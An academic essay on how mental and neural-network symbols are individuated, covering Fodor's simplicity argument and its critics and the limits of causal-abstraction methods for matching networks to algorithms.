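Schneider supports the first argument by pointing out that programmers would find it odd to say that two symbols of the same type have different causal roles in a program. The third argument is easiest to see in a Frege case. If a psychologist puts two symbols with different roles into one category, a generalisation that is true of one will sometimes be false of the other. A generalisation that leaves out the difference may be true, but it won't explain why someone asks for Cicero's speeches and ignores Tully's.

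A symbol's "total" role covers every law that involves it. In a reply to Piccinini's comments on her work, *On Individuating LOT Symbols*, Schneider makes this precise with a technique called *Ramsification*, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. One writes down all the laws, replaces the names of the symbols with variables, and says that there are things that satisfy the result. For the two inner units of the umbrella network, this gives

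$$\exists x\,\exists y\,[L_1(x) \wedge L_2(y) \wedge L_3(x) \wedge L_4(x,y)].$$

In words, there are states x and y such that x comes on when the text contains "rain" ($L_1$), y comes on when the text contains "suppose" ($L_2$), x turns on the list of consequences ($L_3$), and x turns on the umbrella unless y is also on ($L_4$). A is whatever fills the place of x. The formula does not mention what A is made of or what A is about. Schneider thinks this is an advantage in Twin Earth cases, because the two men by their swimming pools can have the same symbols and differ only in what the symbols mean.

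Schneider's *pragmatic atomism* combines this rule with reference. In her view, a concept consists of a symbol and what it refers to, so someone can have two concepts of the same Roman. The symbol's role includes how quickly a person can recognise or categorise something. Block would leave speed out of conceptual role, so two symbols that differ for Schneider could have the same conceptual role for Block.

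### The problem of shared symbols

If every law counts, two people are unlikely ever to share a symbol. In Aydede's example, you tend to conclude that someone is neurotic when you learn that he is a bachelor, and I do not. We both conclude that he is unmarried, but our symbols for bachelors have different total roles, so they count as different symbols.

It is natural to reply that only part of the role should count. Aydede argues that no part will do:

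1. General rules of logic cannot distinguish one symbol from another, because with a suitable "if … then" sentence they can lead from any sentence to any other.
2. The role must therefore include specific steps, such as the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried".
3. There are too few steps that people take as a matter of law, whatever else they believe, to give every symbol a role of its own.
4. Adding more steps makes the roles distinctive, but people then no longer share them.
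5. Therefore, no choice of steps gives each symbol a role that is both distinctive and widely shared.

The right steps are hard to find. Even the seemingly safe step from "star" to "celestial object" is doubtful, because some ancient Greeks reportedly thought that stars were holes in the celestial spheres through which a cosmic fire showed. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Aydede doesn't claim to prove, though he notes that Block and others who favour conceptual roles accept something like it.

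This is the same holism that threatens conceptual-role semantics, and Aydede thinks that is no coincidence. Whether a theory treats a mental sentence's role as its narrow content or as its syntax, it needs the same shareable roles, and calling them "syntax" makes them no easier to find. In *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism* (1998), Aydede uses this against the philosopher Stephen Stich, who wanted psychology to drop content and sort mental sentences by role, partly because he thought contents were too holistic for science. If holism rules out contents, it should also rule out Stich's syntactic types. The argument is also a problem for Fodor, who rejected roles as a theory of content because they were holistic and then used them to distinguish symbols with the same content.

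Fodor's exchange test is also hard to extend to two machines. The extended test would count two tokens as matching if both machines would treat them identically in every computational context. Aydede points out that we only know what "identically" means here if the machines have the same architecture and program, and perhaps the same background information. If we assume all that, it is trivial that they can share symbols.

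Schneider replies that psychology can manage without shared symbols. Some of its laws concern what people think about, whatever symbols they use, so they can cover everyone. Frege cases require attention to symbols, but only within each person. Rupert quotes a principle from a 2005 paper of hers. Roughly, if a system has two symbols for one thing, has not linked them, and needs the link to succeed, it will appear to act irrationally towards that thing, other things being equal. The principle applies to Oedipus and to anyone else who makes such a mistake, even if no two of them share a symbol.

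The reviewer raises two difficulties for this. First, a symbol's total role changes whenever its owner learns something, even within one person. Oedipus presumably noticed new things about Jocasta every day, yet he had to remember that she was his wife. Second, words such as "ghost" and "soul" arguably refer to nothing. A generalisation about people who are afraid of ghosts therefore cannot rely on a shared reference and seems to need something else that these people share. The reviewer adds that some symbols need less than a total role. A small set of legal moves makes a chess piece a bishop, and a few rules of inference may be enough for a logical symbol such as "and".

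Piccinini suggests a similar simplification for symbols in general. He would sort them by their *primitive* computational role, the way a symbol affects the basic parts and operations of the system, rather than by their total role. People with the same basic architecture could then share symbols even if they held different beliefs. Piccinini also doubts that anyone could discover a total role, since one might have to test the system under every possible condition. Schneider answers that scientists never test a law under every condition, even in physics. She likes the general idea of looking at mechanisms but asks what a primitive role would be in a brain, since neuroscience has no clear way of sorting the states of the central system. The proposal is therefore more promising for computers, whose basic operations we know.

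### Shared behaviour without shared symbols

Rupert tries to explain what people in Frege cases have in common without assuming that they share symbols. He imagines that Superman is real and standing beside a television crew, dressed as the reporter Clark Kent, when a villain approaches. Some of the crowd know who he is and beg him for help. The others run away, although many of them wish Superman were there. Saying that everyone who ran had a Superman symbol and a Clark Kent symbol, and was using only the second, would treat the two symbols as types that the whole group shares, which Rupert wants to avoid.

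On Rupert's account, each runner has two symbols for this man, and the pair need not be the same in any two runners. One symbol is linked to states about red capes and flying, and the other to states about glasses and the evening news. Seeing the man in glasses activates the second symbol, which leads to the belief that he is mild-mannered and weak. People don't generally ask weak men to fight off villains, so the runners flee. The runners share both a contrast between two symbols and the contents of the states linked to each symbol. Rupert calls the explanation *quasi-syntactic* because it uses facts about both form and content. Having two symbols is a matter of form, but we identify the active one by the contents of other states.

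Fodor raised an objection to Rupert that resembles Aydede's. People's networks of belief overlap only in part, so sharing a network may be no easier than sharing a symbol. Rupert replies that the runners need to share only the beliefs that made them run, and that we can identify these beliefs by what they refer to. This seems right for the crowd. Identifying the beliefs this way would be harder if the linked states were themselves Frege cases, for instance if some runners had two unconnected symbols for weakness. "Ghost" has no referent, so the explanation would have to rely on the links alone.

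Many people will still feel that "Superman is here" and "Clark Kent is here" express different thoughts, which would make this a difference in content. Rupert thinks this feeling comes from how we learn words. Children learn many words by learning what to infer from them. A useful rule of thumb is that words with different inferences refer to different things, but it can mislead them. A child who has learned about uncles in one setting and brothers in another may refuse to believe that Uncle Henry is a parent's brother. This plausibly explains how the feeling could arise even if it were mistaken. Showing that it is mistaken would also require a reason to keep inferences out of content, and Fodor and Block disagree about whether inferences belong there.

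### Within one system and across systems

Role is the best rule for comparing tokens within one system at one time. Fodor's test separates "Cicero" from "Tully". Physical similarity is useful evidence, but role determines which physical differences matter. Holism is not a problem here, because both tokens have the same background of beliefs. Over longer periods, each new belief changes the role, so causal ancestry is a better rule. Some critics also object that a symbol sorted by its role cannot then explain that role, but this is a separate problem.

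No rule for sorting symbols into types across systems does everything we might want. Sorting by meaning works best, since two people can refer to Cicero whatever else they believe about him. Where reference is too coarse, Rupert's contrasts add some detail. We can therefore be fairly confident that a person has two symbols for Cicero, but it is much less clear what it would mean for your symbol to differ in form from mine.

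### Two training runs of one network

The same problem comes up when an engineer trains a network twice on the same texts, starting from different random connection strengths. The two resulting networks may give the same outputs but use different directions to represent the same things.

The umbrella network illustrates this if its two inner units can take any value. In run 1, as before, the direction for rain is (1, 0) and the direction for supposition is (0, 1). In run 2, they are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). "Suppose it is raining" produces the sum of the two directions, which is (1, 1) in run 1 and (1.4, 0.2) in run 2. Reading run 2's state along its own directions gives 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1 for rain and 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 1 for supposition. If run 2's outputs depend on these readings just as run 1's depend on A and B, both runs give the same outputs for every text.

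An investigator who sorted directions by physical similarity would get this badly wrong. The rain direction in run 1 extends 0.6 along the rain direction in run 2 but 0.8 along the supposition direction, so the investigator would match rain with supposition. Role gives the right match. The formula

$$(a, b) \;\mapsto\; (0.6a + 0.8b,\; 0.8a - 0.6b)$$

translates every state of run 1 into the state of run 2 that has the same causes and effects. The two rain directions then have the same total role, and even Schneider's demanding rule counts them as the same symbol. The difference between them is like a difference in handwriting.

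Real training runs are unlikely to match this closely. They share an architecture, as Piccinini's proposal requires, but a trained network's connection strengths serve as both its program and its background information, and these differ between the runs. If run 2 had also learned to connect rain with cancelled picnics, its rain direction would have a different total role and would count as a different symbol. An investigator could accept an approximate translation instead, but would then have to decide which differences in role to ignore. Rupert's approach avoids some of this difficulty because an investigator can ask whether each run has separate states for Cicero and Tully, and what each state is linked to, without first matching directions between the runs.

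Two runs can behave the same without even an approximate translation between their internal states. Run 2 might have turned out like the earlier network with two rain units, R and S, whose outputs match those of the original. In that network, "The shop is shut" and "Suppose the shop is shut" produce the same internal state, with both units off. In the original they produce different states, because B comes on for the supposition. No one-to-one translation can turn two states into one, so the two runs would differ in their internal organisation. But the difference would be between two whole sets of symbols. Calling it a difference in form between B and its counterpart would be misleading, because nothing in the second network marks suppositions in general, so B has no counterpart there.

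## Fodor on symbols whose effects depend on context

A symbol can have different effects in different places without becoming a different symbol. In Roman numerals, for example, the letter I adds one in VI and subtracts one in IV. Fodor thought that the effects of thoughts also depend on context, in ways that are much harder to explain. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he argued from this that computation explains only part of the mind.

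Fodor still considered the computational theory by far the best theory of cognition available. He defined a computation as a causal process that is "syntactically driven", and he thought that such processes explain *local* mental processes well. Parsing a sentence is a typical example, because it draws on little information from elsewhere in the mind. He doubted that they explain *global* processes, such as planning a trip, where almost anything one knows might matter. He had expressed the same doubts in the last chapter of *The Language of Thought* in 1975.

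### Why a symbol keeps its syntax

For Fodor, a representation's syntax consists only of its parts and their arrangement. *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do* (Wilson, 2004) quotes a passage in which he compares syntax to spelling. One can find out how a word is spelled without looking at the words around it, and how a sentence is built without looking at other sentences.

Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, call this requirement *context insensitivity*. The properties that make something a particular expression in the language of thought must not depend on the thinker's other beliefs and desires. These properties have to include more than grammar. "Dog" and "tree" are both nouns, so under a rule based only on grammar they would be the same symbol. Ludwig and Schneider think Fodor's problem comes up whichever rule we use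 to tell them apart.

They defend the requirement with a dilemma. Suppose the syntax of the mental sentence *no wind tomorrow* depends partly on the plan it belongs to, so that it has one syntax in a plan to sail and another in a plan to drive. Either we can recognise it as the same sentence in both plans in some other way, or we can't.

If we can, then laws about syntax will not be laws about that sentence. For example, people who think there will be no wind tomorrow generally expect flags to hang limp, whether they plan to sail or drive. A law about syntax would not cover both groups, because their sentences would differ in syntax.

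If we can't, no sentence ever belongs to two plans. Someone who planned to sail and then decided to drive would lose the thought that there will be no wind and acquire a different one, although their view of the weather hadn't changed. In both cases, we lose generalisations about what one thought does in different contexts, and these are what we wanted from a theory of mental processes.

This is a good argument against using context to decide which symbol a token is, but it doesn't rule out other syntactic properties that depend on context. A word can be the third word on one page and the tenth on another and still have the same spelling.

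The requirement fits awkwardly with Schneider's rule for sorting symbols. If a symbol's total role changes whenever its owner learns something, as her reviewer objected, then syntax depends on beliefs. One possible solution is to define the total role to include what the symbol would do in every possible context, including those with the new belief. Learning would then change the context but not the role.

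Wilson objects that computational properties are not local. Symbols shaped like "A" and "A → B" lead to one shaped like "B" only in a system with a rule for this step, so whether a shape matters to a computation depends on the whole system. This is true, but a system's rules can stay the same while its beliefs and plans change. Wilson's point makes it harder to compare symbols across systems with different rules, but Ludwig and Schneider need only a symbol that stays the same as one thinker's attitudes change.

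### The argument from simplicity

In Fodor's example, the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow seriously complicates the plans of someone who intends to sail to Chicago, but makes no difference to someone who intends to drive there. The thought has the same syntax in both cases.

Ludwig and Schneider suggest that one might measure a plan's complexity by the number of steps it takes to reach the goal. With some invented plans, the effect of the thought might look like this:

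| Plan | If there is wind | If there is no wind | Change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail to Chicago | Walk to the marina, sail | Walk to the marina, buy fuel, use the motor | +1 |
| Drive to Chicago | Fetch the car, drive | Fetch the car, drive | 0 |
| Have a barbecue | Put up a windbreak, light the charcoal | Light the charcoal | −1 |

Fodor argues that a thought's simplicity can't just be the number of basic symbols in it. The thought *no wind tomorrow* contains the same number of symbols every time, and adding a fixed number can't make the boat trip more complicated and the barbecue simpler.

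He presents his argument in ordinary prose. Ludwig and Schneider reconstruct it in ten numbered lines, which one can shorten as follows:

1. The simplicity of a plan or theory is relevant to thinking.
2. A thought can make a plan or theory simpler or more complicated, so what it contributes to simplicity is relevant to thinking too.
3. If thinking is classical computation, what a thought contributes must depend on its syntax and so must be the same in every context.
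4. If what a thought contributes is the same in every context, it must raise or lower the simplicity of every plan or theory by the same amount.
5. The same thought can greatly complicate one plan and make little difference to another.
6. Therefore, thinking is not all classical computation.

The phrase "constant increment", for the fixed amount in premise 4, is Fodor's own.

Besides simplicity, Fodor discusses *conservatism*, which concerns how disruptive it would be to abandon a belief. Giving up the belief that a neighbour owns a cat disrupts little if nothing else depends on it, but it disrupts more if the cat is the only explanation for the scratches on the fence. In *Yes, it does*, another reply to the book, Schneider says that such properties all depend on how a mental sentence interacts with a larger set of sentences, and that the sentence's type alone doesn't determine them.

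Wilson doubts premise 1, or at least Fodor's use of it. Simplicity may be part of an ideal of rationality that people only approximate. And even if people's beliefs do tend to be simple, the processes that produce them need not be global, since a process can produce simple beliefs without measuring their simplicity. But people do sometimes choose a plan because it is simpler, and a theory of thinking has to explain that as well.

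In the sailing example, the two plans differ in content, but the thought that there will be no wind has the same content and syntax in both. This is so even if simplicity, relevance and centrality are semantic properties of sets of beliefs, as Clarke describes them in *The Mind Almost Works That Way*. The example therefore involves one thought in two contexts, like unit A in the umbrella network when B is on and when B is off, rather than two thoughts that differ in form or content.

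### Two versions of the computational theory

Fodor distinguishes two versions of the computational theory of mind (CTM) and argues against the one he calls E(CTM), according to which "only essential properties of a mental representation determine its causal role". An essential property is one that a representation can't lose without becoming a different representation. For example, containing a negation is an essential property of *no wind tomorrow*.

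According to M(CTM), a representation's role in thinking "supervenes on some syntactic facts or other". Two cases can therefore differ in the representation's role only if they also differ in some syntactic fact. M(CTM) allows this to be a fact about the representation's relations to other representations, not only about its own parts.

For example, suppose the plan to sail includes the assumption *wind tomorrow*. The thought *no wind tomorrow* then negates one of the plan's assumptions. This is a syntactic fact, because a process could detect it by comparing the two sentences symbol by symbol, without knowing their meanings. It is also relational, because the same thought doesn't negate anything in the plan to drive, which includes no assumptions about wind. M(CTM) can therefore allow for the thought's different effects on the two plans straight away.

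Fodor thought that this flexibility comes at the price of classical computation. A classical process responds to the internal structure of the representation it is working on. It can get from "P and Q" to "P" because "P" is one of the parts, and it doesn't matter what else is in memory. A process that responded to the relation between "P and Q" and some other sentence would need access to more than that structure. Fodor therefore concluded that M(CTM) is not compatible with the view that the mind has "Classical Turing architecture", meaning that it is organised in roughly the same way as the simple symbol-reading machine that Alan Turing described. (There are alternatives to this architecture, such as Paul Smolensky's neural networks, in which the pattern that represents a constituent can itself vary with context. M(CTM) is also so permissive that one may wonder what it excludes.)

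A classical process could respond to the relation if the thought and the plan were parts of one long representation, because the relation would then belong to that representation's internal structure. This would work well enough for a plan with a few assumptions. But nearly anything a person believes may turn out to bear on a plan, so the long representation might have to include all of it. Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), reads Fodor as warning that a computer built on M(CTM) would have to take in an implausibly large database at once.

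### Contribution and result

The main objection to the argument uses a distinction that Fodor himself draws, with an example he credits to Paolo Casalegno. Call a text "globally odd" if it contains an odd number of words. Adding "John loves Mary" to a text of 10 words gives 13, which is odd, but adding it to a text of 11 words gives 14, which is even. Fodor says that the sentence contributes three words every time, and that only the *result* of this contribution depends on the text. Having three words is a syntactic property of the sentence, so the example is no problem for E(CTM).

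Ludwig and Schneider think that the same is true of simplicity. Write Δ(b, T) for the change in complexity that comes from adding a belief b to a plan or theory T. Premise 4 assumes that if b's contribution is constant, there is a number k, which may differ from one belief to another, such that

$$\Delta(b, T) = k_b \quad \text{for every } T.$$

But a constant contribution requires only that

$$\Delta(b, T) = F(s_b, T),$$

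where s is the syntax of the belief, which never changes, and F is a fixed rule for getting from the syntax and the plan to the change in complexity. In the table above, for example, F could add a step when the new thought contradicts something the plan relies on, and remove one when the thought makes a precaution unnecessary. The thought has the same syntax in all three rows, and the changes of +1, 0 and −1 come from the plans.

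The same physical change can also have different effects in different contexts. Ludwig and Schneider point out that adding a gram of matter to the Moon would hardly affect its size, whereas adding the same amount to a star on the brink of collapse might affect its size enormously.

They also argue that Fodor's definition of simplicity defeats his argument. He defines a thought's simplicity as whatever determines, for any theory, how much the thought complicates or simplifies that theory. So a single property has to determine the results for all theories, and the thought has to have it whichever theory it belongs to. But according to premise 5, the results differ between theories, so a constant property can have varying results, which premise 4 denies.

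Fodor anticipated the comparison with word counts and rejected it. He says that representations contribute the same syntactic structures in every context, but thoughts don't contribute the same *degree of complexity* to every theory. He seems to want *no wind tomorrow* to have a fixed amount of complexity, just as it has a fixed count of three words, but no such amount exists.

This is true, but it helps Fodor only if a thought can affect a plan's complexity in no other way. Ludwig and Schneider consider a revised argument that adds two assumptions. The first is that a thought affects a plan's complexity by having some degree of the same kind of complexity. The second is that when a part and a whole have the same kind of property, the part's amount is added to the whole's.

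Both assumptions are doubtful. A belief about the wind, unlike a plan, has no steps. Ludwig and Schneider argue that treating a theory as one long belief, with its parts joined by "and", doesn't solve this problem for theories, because people hold some of their beliefs more firmly than others, and this affects how they adjust a theory to fit new evidence. Someone who is nearly certain that a bus is reliable may come up with a complicated explanation of why it is late, whereas someone less certain just stops believing that it is reliable. One long belief would have only one degree of confidence, so it would leave out these differences.

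Ludwig and Schneider give a counterexample to the assumption about adding, using shapes whose complexity is measured by their number of sides. Three equal squares can form an L, which has six sides. Putting a fourth square in the notch makes one large square, which has four. Putting a fifth square against the right-hand side of the large square, level with the bottom, makes a shape with six sides again. The fourth and fifth squares have four sides each, but adding the fourth reduces the complexity of the whole by two, while adding the fifth increases it by two.

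A small neural network can show the same pattern. Suppose one unit is on when there will be no wind, another is on when the plan is to sail, and both are connected to a unit for buying fuel. Each active unit contributes 1, and the fuel unit comes on if the total is greater than 1.5. When there will be no wind, the fuel unit comes on if the plan is to sail, because the total is 2, but stays off if the plan is to drive, because the total is only 1. The no-wind unit contributes 1 in both cases, so we don't need to suppose that its type has changed.

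Premise 4 is therefore false, and Fodor's argument fails as it stands. But word counts and simplicity still differ in an important way. To work out whether adding "John loves Mary" will give a text an odd number of words, we only need to know whether it has an odd number already. We may need to know a great deal about a theory to work out how much a new belief will complicate it, and nobody has found a short summary that would do instead. The formula with F in it implies that a fixed rule exists, but not that a mind could apply the rule in a reasonable time.

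### Does the reply give up E(CTM)?

Ludwig and Schneider deny that making the result depend on the thought and the plan together amounts to adopting M(CTM). The mass of the gram and the mass of the star together determine what happens to the star, but neither mass is a relation. Similarly, the syntax of *no wind tomorrow* can combine with the syntax of the other sentences in a plan without becoming relational.

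Whether this is a good answer depends on what it means for essential properties to determine a causal role. Fodor can hardly have meant that they determine what a representation does on each occasion, regardless of what else is present. E(CTM) would then be false even of simple logic programs, which are his model of classical computation. In such a program, "P" leads to "Q" when "if P then Q" is also present but not when it is absent, although "P" has the same essential properties both times.

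More plausibly, essential properties determine what a representation would do in each possible set of surroundings. This fits our use of "causal role" to mean what a state produces *given* the other states present. On this reading, the thought about the wind has a single causal role, which includes complicating plans to sail and not affecting plans to drive, so it is not a counterexample to E(CTM).

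E(CTM) could still be false. Ludwig and Schneider admit that defining a property as "whatever explains all these effects" doesn't always guarantee a constant property, because there may be no such property, or more than one. They regard this as an empirical question. For E(CTM) to be false in the way Fodor suggests, thoughts would need properties that exist only when other thoughts are present and that appear in basic laws that don't follow from the parts, their arrangement and the laws governing them.

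They think this is unlikely because science hasn't needed such laws elsewhere. Kepler's laws, for example, are about planets, and whether something is a planet depends on its relations to other bodies. But more fundamental laws explain Kepler's laws without using the notion of a planet. This gives us some reason to expect the same of thoughts. The evidence is rather indirect, though, and even if thoughts do have the constant properties we would then expect, those properties might not be syntactic.

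### What a process has to look at

Pinker finds the sailing example unconvincing. He says that even the stupidest reasoning system would check the wind before sailing but not before driving. Such a program can use the same symbol for *no wind tomorrow* in both cases, and the different effects come from its instructions for sailing and driving.

This works because a programmer knew that wind matters to sailing. But suppose the thought is that the marina owner's daughter is getting married tomorrow. That will complicate a plan to sail if the marina closes for the wedding, and few programmers would include a check for weddings. The system would have to find the connection itself, without searching all its stored information. This is usually called the *relevance problem*. Ludwig and Schneider distinguish it from Fodor's argument about simplicity. The relevance problem concerns the time a computation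 would take, and it would remain even if everything relevant to thinking depended on syntax.

Pinker replies that computers need not work the way Fodor assumes. In a *constraint satisfaction network*, each unit stands for a possible state of affairs. Units for states that fit together increase each other's activity, and units for states that conflict reduce it. One example is a network that interprets the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that can be seen in two ways. Its units stand for small pieces of an interpretation, such as one corner being closer than another. They affect one another until the network settles on a consistent cube, even though no unit responds to the drawing as a whole. Pinker suggests that simplicity and consistency among beliefs could arise in a similar way. This supports Wilson's distinction between a global product and a global process.

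It doesn't show that such a network could handle all of a person's beliefs. Pinker doesn't claim that current models are adequate, but he thinks they undermine Fodor's claim to have found a problem of principle. *Fodor's riddle of abduction* makes the related proposal that non-computational associations retrieve the relevant information from memory and computation then keeps the reasoning coherent. Fodor could accept this and keep his conclusion, because the proposal also implies that not all thinking is computation.

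Another answer is that people use rules of thumb to decide what is relevant. Fodor replies that choosing the right rule of thumb can be just as hard as the original problem. If I'm not sure whether to invest in potatoes, I may decide to follow Jones's advice, but how far to trust Jones depends on many other things I believe. Pinker points out that people often choose badly, for example by investing because a brother-in-law told them to or because a stranger on the telephone sounded confident. If human judgement is this unreliable, a theory of it doesn't need to explain perfect sensitivity to everything a person knows. That seems right about investments, but people are very good at noticing everyday complications like the wedding, and a theory still has to explain how they do it.

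Fodor sometimes presents his case as an explanation of decades of failure in cognitive science rather than as a proof. That version doesn't depend on premise 4. But the record has changed since 2000, and language models can now easily explain why calm weather is bad for a sailing trip and irrelevant to a drive. Their success doesn't clearly support classical computation either, because it is an open question whether anything in them works like a classical symbol.

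### One symbol, a tag or two symbols

Fodor's argument is about thoughts, mental representations and their syntax. Applying it to markers and contextual modifiers, as defined earlier, is a reconstruction, as is the classification of cases below.

Suppose a network that plans trips has a marker, N, that is active whenever the weather will be calm. N leads to buying fuel when the trip is by boat, but not when it is by car. Three things could explain this difference.

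The simplest explanation is that N is the same symbol in both trips and only the symbols around it differ. N always makes the same contribution, and a fixed rule combines this with the rest of the plan. This is how the small network with the fuel unit works. The explanation predicts that if we move the token of N from the car trip to the boat trip, the network will buy fuel as usual. N then passes Fodor's exchange test from the previous section, and it has the same form and content in both trips. This is compatible with his requirement that syntax stay the same, because that requirement allows the results to vary.

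N might also have a tag. An earlier process might compare the weather with the plan and, if calm weather is a problem, attach a component to N that means roughly "deal with this". Later processes would then respond to N and the tag without looking at the rest of the plan. The tag therefore makes a relational fact part of a larger representation, where a classical process can respond to it. N itself stays the same, but N with the tag differs in form from N alone, and may differ in content too.

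Even with tags, something still has to work out where to put them, which is the hard part of the problem. Tags also have to be kept up to date, which gives the investigator a way to detect them. If the traveller decides to drive after all and the tag stays in place, the network will still buy fuel for the boat. If N's effects instead depended directly on the symbols that accompany it, they would change as soon as the plan did. A tag should also appear on other symbols, such as one for the marina being closed. If the extra component appears only with N, it is harder to distinguish from a part of N.

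Finally, there could be two symbols for calm weather, one for boat trips and one for car trips. Moving the car symbol into a boat trip should then stop the network from buying fuel, even though the rest of the plan is about sailing. The two symbols would differ in form and might well have the same content. But this explanation has the drawback that Ludwig and Schneider's dilemma describes. If the network learned on boat trips that flags hang limp in calm weather, it would have to learn this again for car trips or have some way of getting from one symbol to the other. So if what the network learns about calm weather on one kind of trip immediately carries over to the other, that is some evidence against two symbols.

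So it isn't enough to find that a marker's effects vary or that the internal states look different. In a transformer, the activation for "calm" will usually differ between a text about boats and a text about cars, as it does for "bank" between a text about rivers and a text about loans. The difference could be a tag, a different symbol, or information about the trip alongside an unchanged symbol.

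## Whether the distinction between form and content is trivial

A difference in form explains something only if that explanation could have been wrong, and there are three reasons to doubt that it could. First, "form" may just be a name for whatever content doesn't explain. Second, if we define syntax broadly enough, we can describe any effect of context as a difference in form. Third, if we may match a network's states to symbols however we like, we can find any symbols we want in it.

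### Form as a leftover

Suppose two states of a network that plans trips both represent calm weather, but only one of them leads to buying fuel. Someone might argue as follows:

1. A difference in form is whatever makes two states with the same content differ in causal role.
2. These two states have the same content and different causal roles.
3. Therefore, they differ in form.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion only restates premise 2. It explains no more than the doctors Molière mocked did when they said that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Premise 1 also conflicts with how we have used "form" so far, because it makes every difference in attitude or surroundings a difference in form.

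Sorting symbols by their total role, as Schneider does, leads to a milder version of the problem. If two tokens count as different symbols because only one leads to buying fuel, the difference between the symbols can't explain the difference in purchases. But it could still predict other behavior, such as whether the network looks up the tides. An investigator could test this by sorting the tokens by purchases and then checking whether the two groups also differ in tide lookups.

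It is better to pick out the markers first. In Greek, lower-case sigma is written ς at the end of a word and σ elsewhere. Anyone can sort these shapes without knowing Greek, and can then ask whether they stand for different sounds. They don't, so this difference in form doesn't affect pronunciation. If form were just a leftover, we could find a difference in form only by first finding a difference in role.

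Gifford (2016), in *Structuring Thought*, defends a version of the physical rule, on which a symbol type is a set of physical properties. This would let us classify mental symbols by their physical properties too. One objection is that brains differ. Gifford replies that people don't need to share concepts, and suggests that their concepts can be counterparts of one another instead.

An investigator could record a network's states for calm weather on many trips and group them by direction before looking at what the network buys. If the groups were unrelated to the purchases, the explanation in terms of form would be wrong. One often needs some information about a state's role to know which physical differences matter. That is acceptable, because the marker only has to be independent of the particular effect being explained.

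### A tag for every context

M(CTM), the permissive version of the computational theory that Fodor distinguished from the version he targeted, counts relations between representations as syntactic. This suggests a way to explain any effect of context. If the thought that there will be no wind affects two plans differently, we can label one token of the thought "with a plan to sail" and the other "with a plan to drive", so that the tokens differ in syntax. This method works for any thought and any effect, so no observation could count against it.

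One can also go to the opposite extreme and attribute every effect to the thought itself. Ludwig and Schneider consider a catch-all property, P, that would allow this. For a representation I, P is the property x such that, whatever system S one adds I to and whatever effect E this has, I's having x determines that the effect is E. Fodor defines a thought's simplicity similarly, but only in terms of effects on how complicated a plan or theory is. Like simplicity on that definition, P can't change from one system to another. It may therefore seem that every effect of context must be due to a constant property of the thought.

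Ludwig and Schneider reject this shortcut because a phrase of the form "the property such that …" picks something out only if exactly one property fits. "The moon of Venus" fails because Venus has no moon, and "the moon of Mars" fails because Mars has two. The definition of P could fail in either way. No property would fit if the thought complicated sailing plans because of a basic law about the pair, which they consider unlikely. More than one property might fit if, for example, every mental sentence had its own fixed address in memory. The sentence's spelling and its address might then each be enough to determine its effects, so both would fit the definition even though only the spelling is syntactic.

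The disposition to have exactly these effects in exactly these systems is a property that always fits. But it is another dormitive virtue, because it only restates the effects and does not explain them.

Ludwig and Schneider still expect to find suitable constant properties, partly because they think anything we can follow from one context to another must have constant properties we recognise it by. This seems right, and it is another reason to pick out markers before looking at their effects. But those properties need not explain what the thing does, just as the label an airline uses to track a suitcase doesn't explain why the suitcase is heavy.

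The tags need a different restriction: each tag should also appear on other symbols and have the same effect on them. In the recipe, the only evidence for a tag is the effect it is meant to explain, and each symbol can have its own tag for each context, so the tags are just new names for whole states.

### Matching states to symbols at will

To say that a system runs a program, someone has to decide which of its states count as which symbols, and if any assignment is allowed, too many systems qualify. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces this problem to arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B, and a rock warming in the sun goes through four slightly different physical states. If we count the rock's first and third states as A and its second and fourth as B, the rock has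 run the program. Searle claimed that by this standard the wall behind him was running a word processor.

David Chalmers replied that running a program requires more than matching one sequence of states. The rock's states must also cause one another in the right way, including in situations that didn't occur. And if the program's states have several parts, each part needs its own physical counterpart. These requirements rule out the rock, at least with the simple matching above.

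With neural networks, we can test what would have happened if an internal state had been different. On the theory of *causal abstraction*, a network runs an algorithm if changing the network has the same results as making the matching change to the algorithm. One common change is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's activation on one input with the same part from another input. For example, say we think the umbrella network runs an algorithm with a variable for supposition. We give the algorithm "It is raining", but set this variable to the value it has for "Suppose the shop is shut". The algorithm then stops recommending an umbrella. If the network also stops recommending one after the same swap, it matches the algorithm in this case. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of cases in which the two match.

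The relevant part of a network may be a direction rather than a unit, so researchers use a reversible function, an *alignment map*, to redescribe the activation in new coordinates. They usually find this map by training. They swap some of the new coordinates and then convert the result back. The formula that translated one training run of the umbrella network into the other was an alignment map. It was linear, meaning each new coordinate was a weighted sum of the old ones, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

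Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the maps, any network matches any algorithm that gives the same answers, provided that:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
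4. One can group the network's units so that the order in which the network computes them fits the order of the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The result covers swaps that use values some input would produce, which are the ones researchers normally test. Roughly, the result holds because each state identifies its input (by assumption 2), so a complicated enough map can work out the input from the state and compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. After a swap, some state leads to the output that the algorithm would give (by assumption 3), so the map can convert the new coordinates back into that state. The map then contains most of the algorithm, and the network only has to supply enough different states.

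The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

The researchers also trained maps, because a theorem about what maps exist doesn't show that anyone could find them. In one task, a small three-layer network received four items, each a list of four numbers, and had to output whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. The researchers tested one algorithm that compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, and another that computes only the first comparison separately. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easier to find earlier in the network. With non-linear maps,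 accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Even in an untrained network, the most complex map achieved over 80% accuracy on the algorithm that compares both pairs.

A third algorithm, which copies the first item before doing anything else, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, roughly what guessing would achieve. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm, since the network's states seemed to contain the first item.

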